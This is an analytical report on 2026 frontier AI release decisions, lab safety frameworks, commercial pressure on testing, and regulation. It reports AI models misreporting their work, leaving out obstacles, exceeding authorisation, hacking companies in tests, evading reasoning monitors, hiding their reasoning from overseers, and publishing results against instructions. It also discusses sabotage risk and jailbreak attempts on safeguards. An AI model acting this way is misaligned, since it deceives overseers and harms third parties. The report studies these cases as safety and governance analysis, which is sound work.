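The later date fits the wording better, because OpenAI lists the halt rule beside the Critical threshold. For models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, the framework calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution". But the earlier date fits the rule's purpose better, because if developing a Critical model is dangerous, it is just as dangerous in the weeks before the lab is sure of the rating.

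A complete halt would also have hindered safety work, because researchers need to run a model to test its safeguards and improve its alignment. A rule that stopped all work could therefore block the research needed to lift the halt. OpenAI could resolve this by defining "further development" to exclude safety research and evaluation, and by stating whether a precautionary designation triggers the halt. On the public evidence, OpenAI probably followed the literal wording of its rule, but outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the standard it used.

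The rule is already more permissive than the one it replaced. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so Astra would not automatically have failed it, but OpenAI would have had to show publicly that its safeguards reduced a Critical model's risk to medium. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI did not invoke the 2025 framework's exception for risks that rivals have already created.

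Critics mostly object that OpenAI judges its own compliance. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. His point applies equally to the halt rule. thezvi doubts the safeguards themselves, writing that he did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks OpenAI introduced for GPT-6.2 Astra to "be enough if it mattered most".

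### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its capabilities, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior. This difference helps explain why Mythos Preview reached a small group of partners and Astra reached no customers.

Restricted access, such as Anthropic's limit to eleven partners doing defensive work, suits a model that is dangerous mainly when people misuse it, because the lab can choose who uses it. It is less suitable for a model that exceeds its instructions, since such a model can attack somebody else's system even when a trustworthy user gives it a harmless task.

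GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and sometimes used outside tools without checking first, even when this could be risky. But it also wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, was better at handling complex jobs by itself and gave up less easily, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when a task gets hard. Stopping at every obstacle makes a model safe but not very useful, while a model that always finds a way around obstacles may bypass a security control.

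OpenAI announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the same day that AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the newer model for exceeding its authorisation but kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which had done the same in AISI's simulations. These decisions could be consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra was worse or if the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra were sufficient. But OpenAI did not publish the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so outsiders can't compare the two models.

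After cancelling the release, OpenAI planned to reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem's cause. He wanted evidence that the improvement holds on other tests.

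OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market listing. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

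One of OpenAI's two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 was the way the model reported its work to users. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect but still worse than GPT-6. A table of all three models' results on the same tests would settle the question, and OpenAI could include the standard required for release.

### Whether wider access helps society adapt

The main safety argument for releasing a powerful model is that people adapt to technology by using it. Security teams can find and fix holes, companies can learn which tasks they shouldn't delegate, and outside researchers can discover faults that the lab missed. If a lab withholds each model until it has resolved every doubt, people may have to cope with a much larger jump in capability later. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for cybersecurity, where it wants defenders to find vulnerabilities before attackers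 do.

A head start helps only if defenders use it quickly. If they fix half of the remaining holes every *d* days, the share still open after *T* days is one half to the power *T*/*d*. Halving the number of holes every 30 days leaves about 3 per cent open after five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and the launch of GPT-6 Astra. If each halving takes five months, half remain open. A one-week head start leaves 85 per cent open even at the faster rate.

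Many organisations may not work at the faster rate. After AISI's December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, admitted that none of this advice was new. Organisations that already know the advice but haven't followed it need money, staff or pressure more than they need a demonstration.

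Attacks are also getting cheaper quickly. A typical successful attack on Zero Energy cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. With GPT-6.2 Astra, released 75 days later, it cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. Defenders could benefit from the same fall in price, but only if they have access to the full model, because the filters that stop a criminal from attacking a company's network also stop the company from testing its own defences the same way.

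This is a strong argument for giving vetted defenders access first, since they can fix many of the holes before anyone else has the model, but a much weaker one for giving everyone the full cyber capabilities at once. Vetted access leaves out many who need help, such as small hospitals and volunteers who maintain widely used software. A lab can reduce this problem by including groups that act for them, as Anthropic did when it gave the Linux Foundation access to Mythos Preview.

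The public can also learn about a model without using it. AISI warned organisations about Astra's abilities in its reports, and it could have published the same results if OpenAI had never released the model. But a report on one simulated network can't replace the experience of millions of people using the model for ordinary work. For faults such as flattery or inaccurate reports of what an agent has done, a lab probably learns more from wide access with good monitoring than from another month of tests, and most of the harm is reversible.

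### Risks of a withheld model

A lab that cancels a release usually still has the model, and staff may continue to use it. Their use can be riskier than a customer's. Researchers often work with versions that rarely refuse, which a malicious employee or an outside thief could misuse. A misaligned model could also sabotage research by changing a few numbers or hiding inconvenient results. Transformer reports that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. That increase gives a misaligned model many more opportunities for sabotage, though it doesn't show that any has happened.

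Internal models have also had weaker protection than public ones. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic's Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI later tested its production safeguards against the break-in and concluded that they would have prevented it.

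A lab's internal use of an unreleased model can harm people who have no access to it. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images that ChatGPT users had supplied to photo-sharing websites.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the evaluations that labs publish before a release may not reflect how they use their models internally. A system card could show that a model is safe for customers, who get it with filters and limited permissions, while staff use the same model with fewer filters and access to the company's code. The lab needs separate evidence that each use is safe.

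In other ways, internal use is safer. A lab knows who its employees are, can record everything they do with a model, and can shut the model down without disrupting customers. An internal model also has far fewer users than a public one, and hardly any of them are trying to commit crimes. Withholding a model therefore removes most of the risk of misuse by strangers, but much less of the risk that the model will act without permission, which depends mostly on how many tasks it performs and what it can access.

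Releasing a model is still no safer than withholding it, because a released model carries the risks of both internal and public use. But a lab should apply its options internally too, by starting with a few teams, limiting the model's access to code and networks, and withdrawing it if it misbehaves. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the unreleased model that had published its benchmark results against instructions.

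## How commercial pressure affects testing and launch dates

A lab that delays a model's release loses sales, and perhaps its lead over rivals, while its staff look for a fault that may not exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute.

### How the pressure reaches testers

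Rivals' plans can influence a launch date. OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. There is no public proof that OpenAI chose either date because of a rival's plans. But a lab that does time a launch around a rival's event can't easily move the date when a test runs late.

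Once a lab has announced a launch date or given one to its partners, its testers need enough evidence to justify a delay, and an unfinished test rarely provides it. This puts them in a weaker position than before, when they could ask whether there was enough evidence to launch.

Investors add to the pressure. In February 2025, Anthropic was about to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned Amodei that people might be able to use it to make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, quotes Amodei as calling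 the delay "painful" because of market pressure. A delay of several months would presumably have been much harder to order.

Much more money now depends on each launch. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion, more than 20 times its valuation in that funding round. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous.

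Faster release cycles leave less time for each test. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. At that pace, a lab that tested a model for six months would have two newer ones ready before it finished. Testers also have to cover more change each week. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

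Safety staff also compete with product teams for computing power. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". His complaint was mainly about long-term research, but launch tests and monitoring need the same chips.

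Safety work also competes with capabilities work for people. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related projects. Some of them lead work on capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This kind of safety work costs a lab salaries and also slows its progress, because these employees can't make the next model more capable while they work on safety.

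### Reports of shortened testing

The best-documented case of rushed testing is GPT-4o. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, had about a week to evaluate the model. Unnamed employees said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the schedule had been squeezed.

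Both sides therefore agreed on the week but disagreed about whether it was enough. The report is also consistent with OpenAI's account that outside red teamers worked for several months, because they tested earlier snapshots. Months of early testing can find many faults, but they can't replace the final checks, which staff run on a nearly finished model when they have the least time.

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who said that staff and outside groups had days to evaluate new models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3.

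OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the process, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR's public remark that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time also supports the newspaper's account, whose eight sources were anonymous.

Automation is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. Suppose testers find a particular fault at a constant rate and take 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within *t* days is

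1 − exp(−*t*/60)

Six months of testing would then find the fault about 95 per cent of the time, and five days about 8 per cent. If automation made the search ten times as fast, five days of testing would find it about 57 per cent of the time, still well below the rate for six months without automation.

How much time automation saves also depends on the type of flaw being tested for. Software can run thousands of hacking exercises overnight, but it can't make cells grow faster in a laboratory study or give an expert more time to think of a new line of attack. A lab that defends a short testing period by citing automation should therefore say which tests it automated and whether it also shortened the others.

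These reports all concern OpenAI, partly because more of its current and former staff have spoken to journalists. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) reports that in June 2024 a group of nine people, mostly former employees, accused the company of putting profits and growth first, and that Kokotajlo said it was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence before anyone else. The lack of similar leaks about test schedules at other labs doesn't show that they test for longer.

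### Staff fears about profits in 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared executives would put profits before safety. The sources described unreleased models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* recounts that staff found the models difficult or impossible to control in some tests.

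Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were also debating whether the labs should keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today reports that another option was to offer them only through products for companies and scientists.

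OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither company directly addressed the fear about profits in its reply.

The Axios report draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a report of this kind, and covers two rival companies, so a single disgruntled team can't explain it. But these outlets don't say how many of the sources raised the fear about profits, and that fear is a prediction about what executives will do. Unlike the 2024 and 2025 reports, the Axios report as these outlets relay it does not identify a test that a lab shortened or a launch date that it refused to move. The report is much better evidence that staff consider the models dangerous than that commercial pressure has already led to an early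 release.

### An invented example of the cost of waiting

A lab can launch too early even if its executives are honest and estimate the risks correctly. Let *p* be the chance that a model has a serious flaw, *q* the chance that more testing finds and fixes it, *L* the harm the flaw would cause, and *C* the cost of the delay. Waiting pays if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

In a hypothetical example, a lab thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and another month of testing has a 50 per cent chance of finding and fixing it. The flaw would cause $20 billion of harm, and the delay would cost $100 million. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.02 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $200 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so society gains by waiting.

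If the firm bears only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation, its expected benefit from waiting is $40 million. That is less than the $100 million cost, so it launches. Waiting would be worth the cost to the firm only if it bore more than half of the harm.

With the same numbers, testing should stop at some point. If the first month finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 1 per cent. A second month, equally likely to catch a flaw if there is one, has an expected benefit of about $100 million, roughly what it costs. A third month would be worth about half as much, so even a firm that bore all the harm would launch after one or two months.

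Competition raises the firm's cost of delay. Suppose $80 million of the $100 million is business that would go to a rival during the delay. If the rival also waited, the delay would cost each firm only $20 million, which is less than the $40 million it expects to gain, so both would be willing to wait. Amodei similarly argues that a coordinated slowdown would let labs take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

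The calculation leaves out people who would benefit from an earlier launch. If a month's delay also cost users $150 million in useful work, the total cost would be $250 million and society would be better off launching. No lab knows these numbers well, and an executive who wants to launch can always choose a lower *p*. Staff could reduce this temptation by writing down their estimates before they know the proposed launch date.

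### OpenAI's competitor clause

Two labs' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

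*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links OpenAI's adjustment clause to growing competitive pressure to deploy models quickly. OpenAI argues that a rival's release raises overall risk and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict filters at OpenAI mostly inconvenience honest customers.

This argument is strongest when the rival's model is just as capable and anyone can use it without restrictions. It is weaker when the rival's safeguards stop some attackers, because a second poorly protected model gives them another chance. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop half of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99 per cent. If the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both models succeeds about 50.5 per cent of the time. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped only 60 per cent, the attacker would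 succeed 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, as its framework requires, but the overall risk would rise by more than a third.

The ban on meaningfully increasing the overall risk should rule out such a change. But OpenAI decides whether an increase is "meaningful", and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree. The public acknowledgement at least lets outsiders object. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using the clause.

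OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly, because the framework doesn't apply these conditions when the Safety Advisory Group reviews the baseline risk from other developers' models. The group could therefore accept a risk more readily because a rival had already created a similar one, without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

Critics objected as soon as OpenAI published the clause. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, who concluded that OpenAI bases its decisions more on competitive pressure than on safety. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called the update a sign that the race to the bottom was speeding up.

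The requirement to stay more protective than the rival partly addresses this problem. If every lab had to stay more protective than the others, none could start a race to weaken safeguards. But a single developer without such a rule could lower the minimum for everyone, and the clause would then allow OpenAI to reduce its own safeguards most of the way to that minimum.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

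In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the safety measures those models needed. The second version of its policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

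Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that it would not have helped anyone for the company to stop on its own while competitors pressed ahead. A careful lab that stops loses its influence over customers, governments and the rest of the industry, and a less careful lab may take its place. Nobody may have expected the company to keep a pledge to stop if doing so would have such bad results, and an honest, weaker promise is more useful than a strong one the company will break under pressure.

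On the other hand, a pause pledge matters most when it is hard to keep. A lab with a large lead can stop for a while without falling behind, but it has the most reason to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy lets it continue. Amodei said in November 2026 that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, the conditions for a pause will rarely exist.

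Any lab can also argue that holding back a model would help less careful rivals. OpenAI can point to xAI, Anthropic to OpenAI, and all of them to labs in China. Some of them may be right, but if every lab relies on this argument, none will delay a release to finish testing.

Anthropic changed a 2023 promise to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign evaluations it had originally promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Some revisions are sensible because labs have learned a great deal since 2023, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab changed a promise because it was badly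 designed or because it became inconvenient.

In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but under the new policy it no longer had a rule that would have made it stop if it was wrong and its rivals were close behind.

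### Delays and cancellations that cost the labs money

Labs do sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release because of what its tests had found. Commercial pressure probably affects decisions more when tests are unfinished, because safety staff have no known fault to show executives, customers and investors. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay is better evidence of whether a lab will wait for unfinished tests, because Anthropic delayed the release before it knew the result, though only by about a week.

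Meta also delayed a Muse model. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that a few weeks earlier, Muse had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. Zuckerberg had a reason to mention the delay, since it supported his case that companies can restrain themselves. The original launch date and the test results would make it easier to judge how much Meta gave up.

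On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the decision. Six weeks is a substantial delay when rivals are only a few months behind. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then.

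This six-week delay concerns training, so it doesn't show that Anthropic will test a finished model for longer before releasing it. The same essay also dealt with releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur reports more narrowly that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. Entrepreneur's account is easier to reconcile with the updates to Mythos and Fable that Anthropic had released that autumn.

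Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. With the company valued at around $1.3 trillion, that rise added at least $175 billion, far more than six weeks of sales could plausibly bring in. One day's trading can't establish that the announcement caused the rise, and the shares may have been recovering after falling below their listing price in premarket trading six days earlier. Still, chief executives could be wrong to expect investors to punish every delay.

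Holding a model back can be good marketing. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the first organizations given access. *Release tension* (2026) recounts that, days later, the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive to explain how it could get access too. Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) suggested that the restriction could benefit the company in the long run. These commercial benefits don't make Anthropic's safety reasons false.

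Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months. Four months is two-thirds of a six-month lead but less than a quarter of an 18-month one, so how much Anthropic gave up by waiting depends heavily on how close its rivals were.

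Labs also leave some models unreleased for reasons other than safety. Anthropic used a model called "Model 2" heavily inside the company in the summer of 2026 and had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of routine research (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A count of withheld models used as evidence of caution should exclude those the lab never intended to sell.

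In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* partly agrees, but says the company only sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them if they become too expensive, as it ended its pledge to pause.

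## Laws and outside evaluators that constrain early release

A law, unlike a voluntary measure, binds a lab whatever its rivals do. Most laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States require a lab to assess a model and report the results, but the lab doesn't need a licence to launch the model, and few authorities can order the lab to withhold it. China is stricter in one respect. A company there must pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot before offering it, though the assessment focuses on harmful or politically sensitive content.

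| Instrument | What the lab must finish before launch | Who checks | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A risk assessment and at least an interim report | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report | The state's attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
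| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| UK and US government testing | Nothing | Government testers, if the lab gives them access | The lab can launch anyway |
| US export controls | Nothing, unless the government issues an order | The Commerce Department | The department can cut off foreign nationals' access |
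| White House accord | Nothing specific | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | No penalty |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level today's flagship models far exceed. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

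The Act leaves most of the practical detail to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing and following the code, or in some other way. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the EU market. It must also assess the model's risks and go ahead only if it judges them acceptable by its own criteria.

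The company then describes all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which is due at the AI Office by launch. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and has already sent an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. A lab that launched on Monday 2 November 2026 could have sent the full report as late as 23 November. This is about as long as the public waited for the cards for deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The lab still has to finish the assessment itself before launch. Customers may never see the report, since the code requires the company to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

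The chapter also requires that evaluation teams have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days (four weeks) as an example for most risks. By comparison, some testers reportedly had less than a week with OpenAI's o3. The teams should also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning.

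A lab must also use independent outside evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or the lab can't find qualified evaluators after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. The first exception saves a lot of repeated work on minor updates, but it requires the lab to know how safe the new model is before outsiders have tested it. OpenAI's rule about "unexpectedly" large increases in capability has the same difficulty.

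Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model directly or through experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

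A fine of this size could change a launch decision. In the invented example in the previous section, a month's delay cost a firm $100 million. If the firm had a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The firm would then expect to lose money by launching a month early if it thought the chance of paying the full fine was above about 7 per cent.

The European Commission can choose to block a model. But a lab that has sent its report can launch without waiting for an answer, so the Commission would usually act after people had started using the model. There seems to be no public case of it forcing a frontier model off the market. A lab can also launch in other countries first, and the EU AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing done before a model reaches the EU market.

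### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, gives their results and describes how far outside evaluators took part.

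Under this rule, a large developer could not lawfully wait until 42 days after release to publish its test results, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025. But SB 53 doesn't specify which tests a lab must run, how long they must last or what result is good enough. A lab could comply by running weak tests for a week and describing them accurately, if its own framework allowed this.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

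It isn't clear how this applies to OpenAI's two frameworks, because OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Promises that appear only in that framework, such as the rule on halting development of a Critical model, may therefore be harder to enforce under SB 53. OpenAI could settle the question by stating which promises it regards as legally binding.

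A large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. A firm that saved $100 million by launching early would have to commit 100 violations before the penalties could cancel the saving. The risk to its reputation is probably a stronger reason to comply. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so employees who won't sign an inaccurate report can point to it. The duty to publish might therefore delay a launch, even though nobody can use SB 53 to order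 a delay.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have made the first judgement, but the attorney general could have challenged it in court. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

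Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, starting in 2028. An audit can check whether a lab ran the tests it described and followed its own rules, which a regulator can't learn from a transparency report alone. But an audit on a fixed schedule doesn't have to finish before any particular launch. At OpenAI's recent pace, a yearly audit would cover about five flagship launches. All but the latest model might already be out of date by then, so the findings would mainly affect the next release.

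### Government testing in the UK and the US

The UK's AISI has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it relies on labs to let it test their models. It can warn a lab privately, advise the British government and publish its results, which it did for GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks after the model had launched.

In September 2026 Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the US had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

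The US government may have been the reason. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to let US authorities test new models before AISI saw them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. One argument for the policy is that a foreign government could otherwise learn about weaknesses in American systems before anyone had fixed them. But if a lab launches as soon as the US tests finish, AISI gets no time to test the model before release. AISI's results for Astra were much less favourable than OpenAI's own, which suggests that losing its pre-release tests would matter.

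US government testing is also voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House finished the testing framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose whether a company took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the review "productive".

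The secrecy makes these reviews hard to use as evidence. If a lab announces that the government has tested its model, readers don't know what standard the testers applied or whether the model met it. The lab could make the same announcement whether the testers found no problems or a long list that it decided to accept.

The US testing centre is also small. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. It has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials. Critics fear politicians could soften its findings. Others think being closer to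 the president could bring it more money and influence. Either could happen, but outsiders can't tell which without published research.

Even when testing is voluntary, a tester can delay a launch if the lab wants its approval or fears its criticism. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to trusted partners at the government's request. A lab that refused such a request would risk a dispute with a government that can put pressure on it in other ways.

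### The export-control order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had already released. The order included foreign nationals living in the US and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

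In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the government had since heard of a narrower way around the safeguards. Its staff reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had identified a few minor security holes that were already known and that other public models could find too. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have only the company's account of the evidence.

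The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted to the wrong people. Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 went back only to a vetted set of US organisations.

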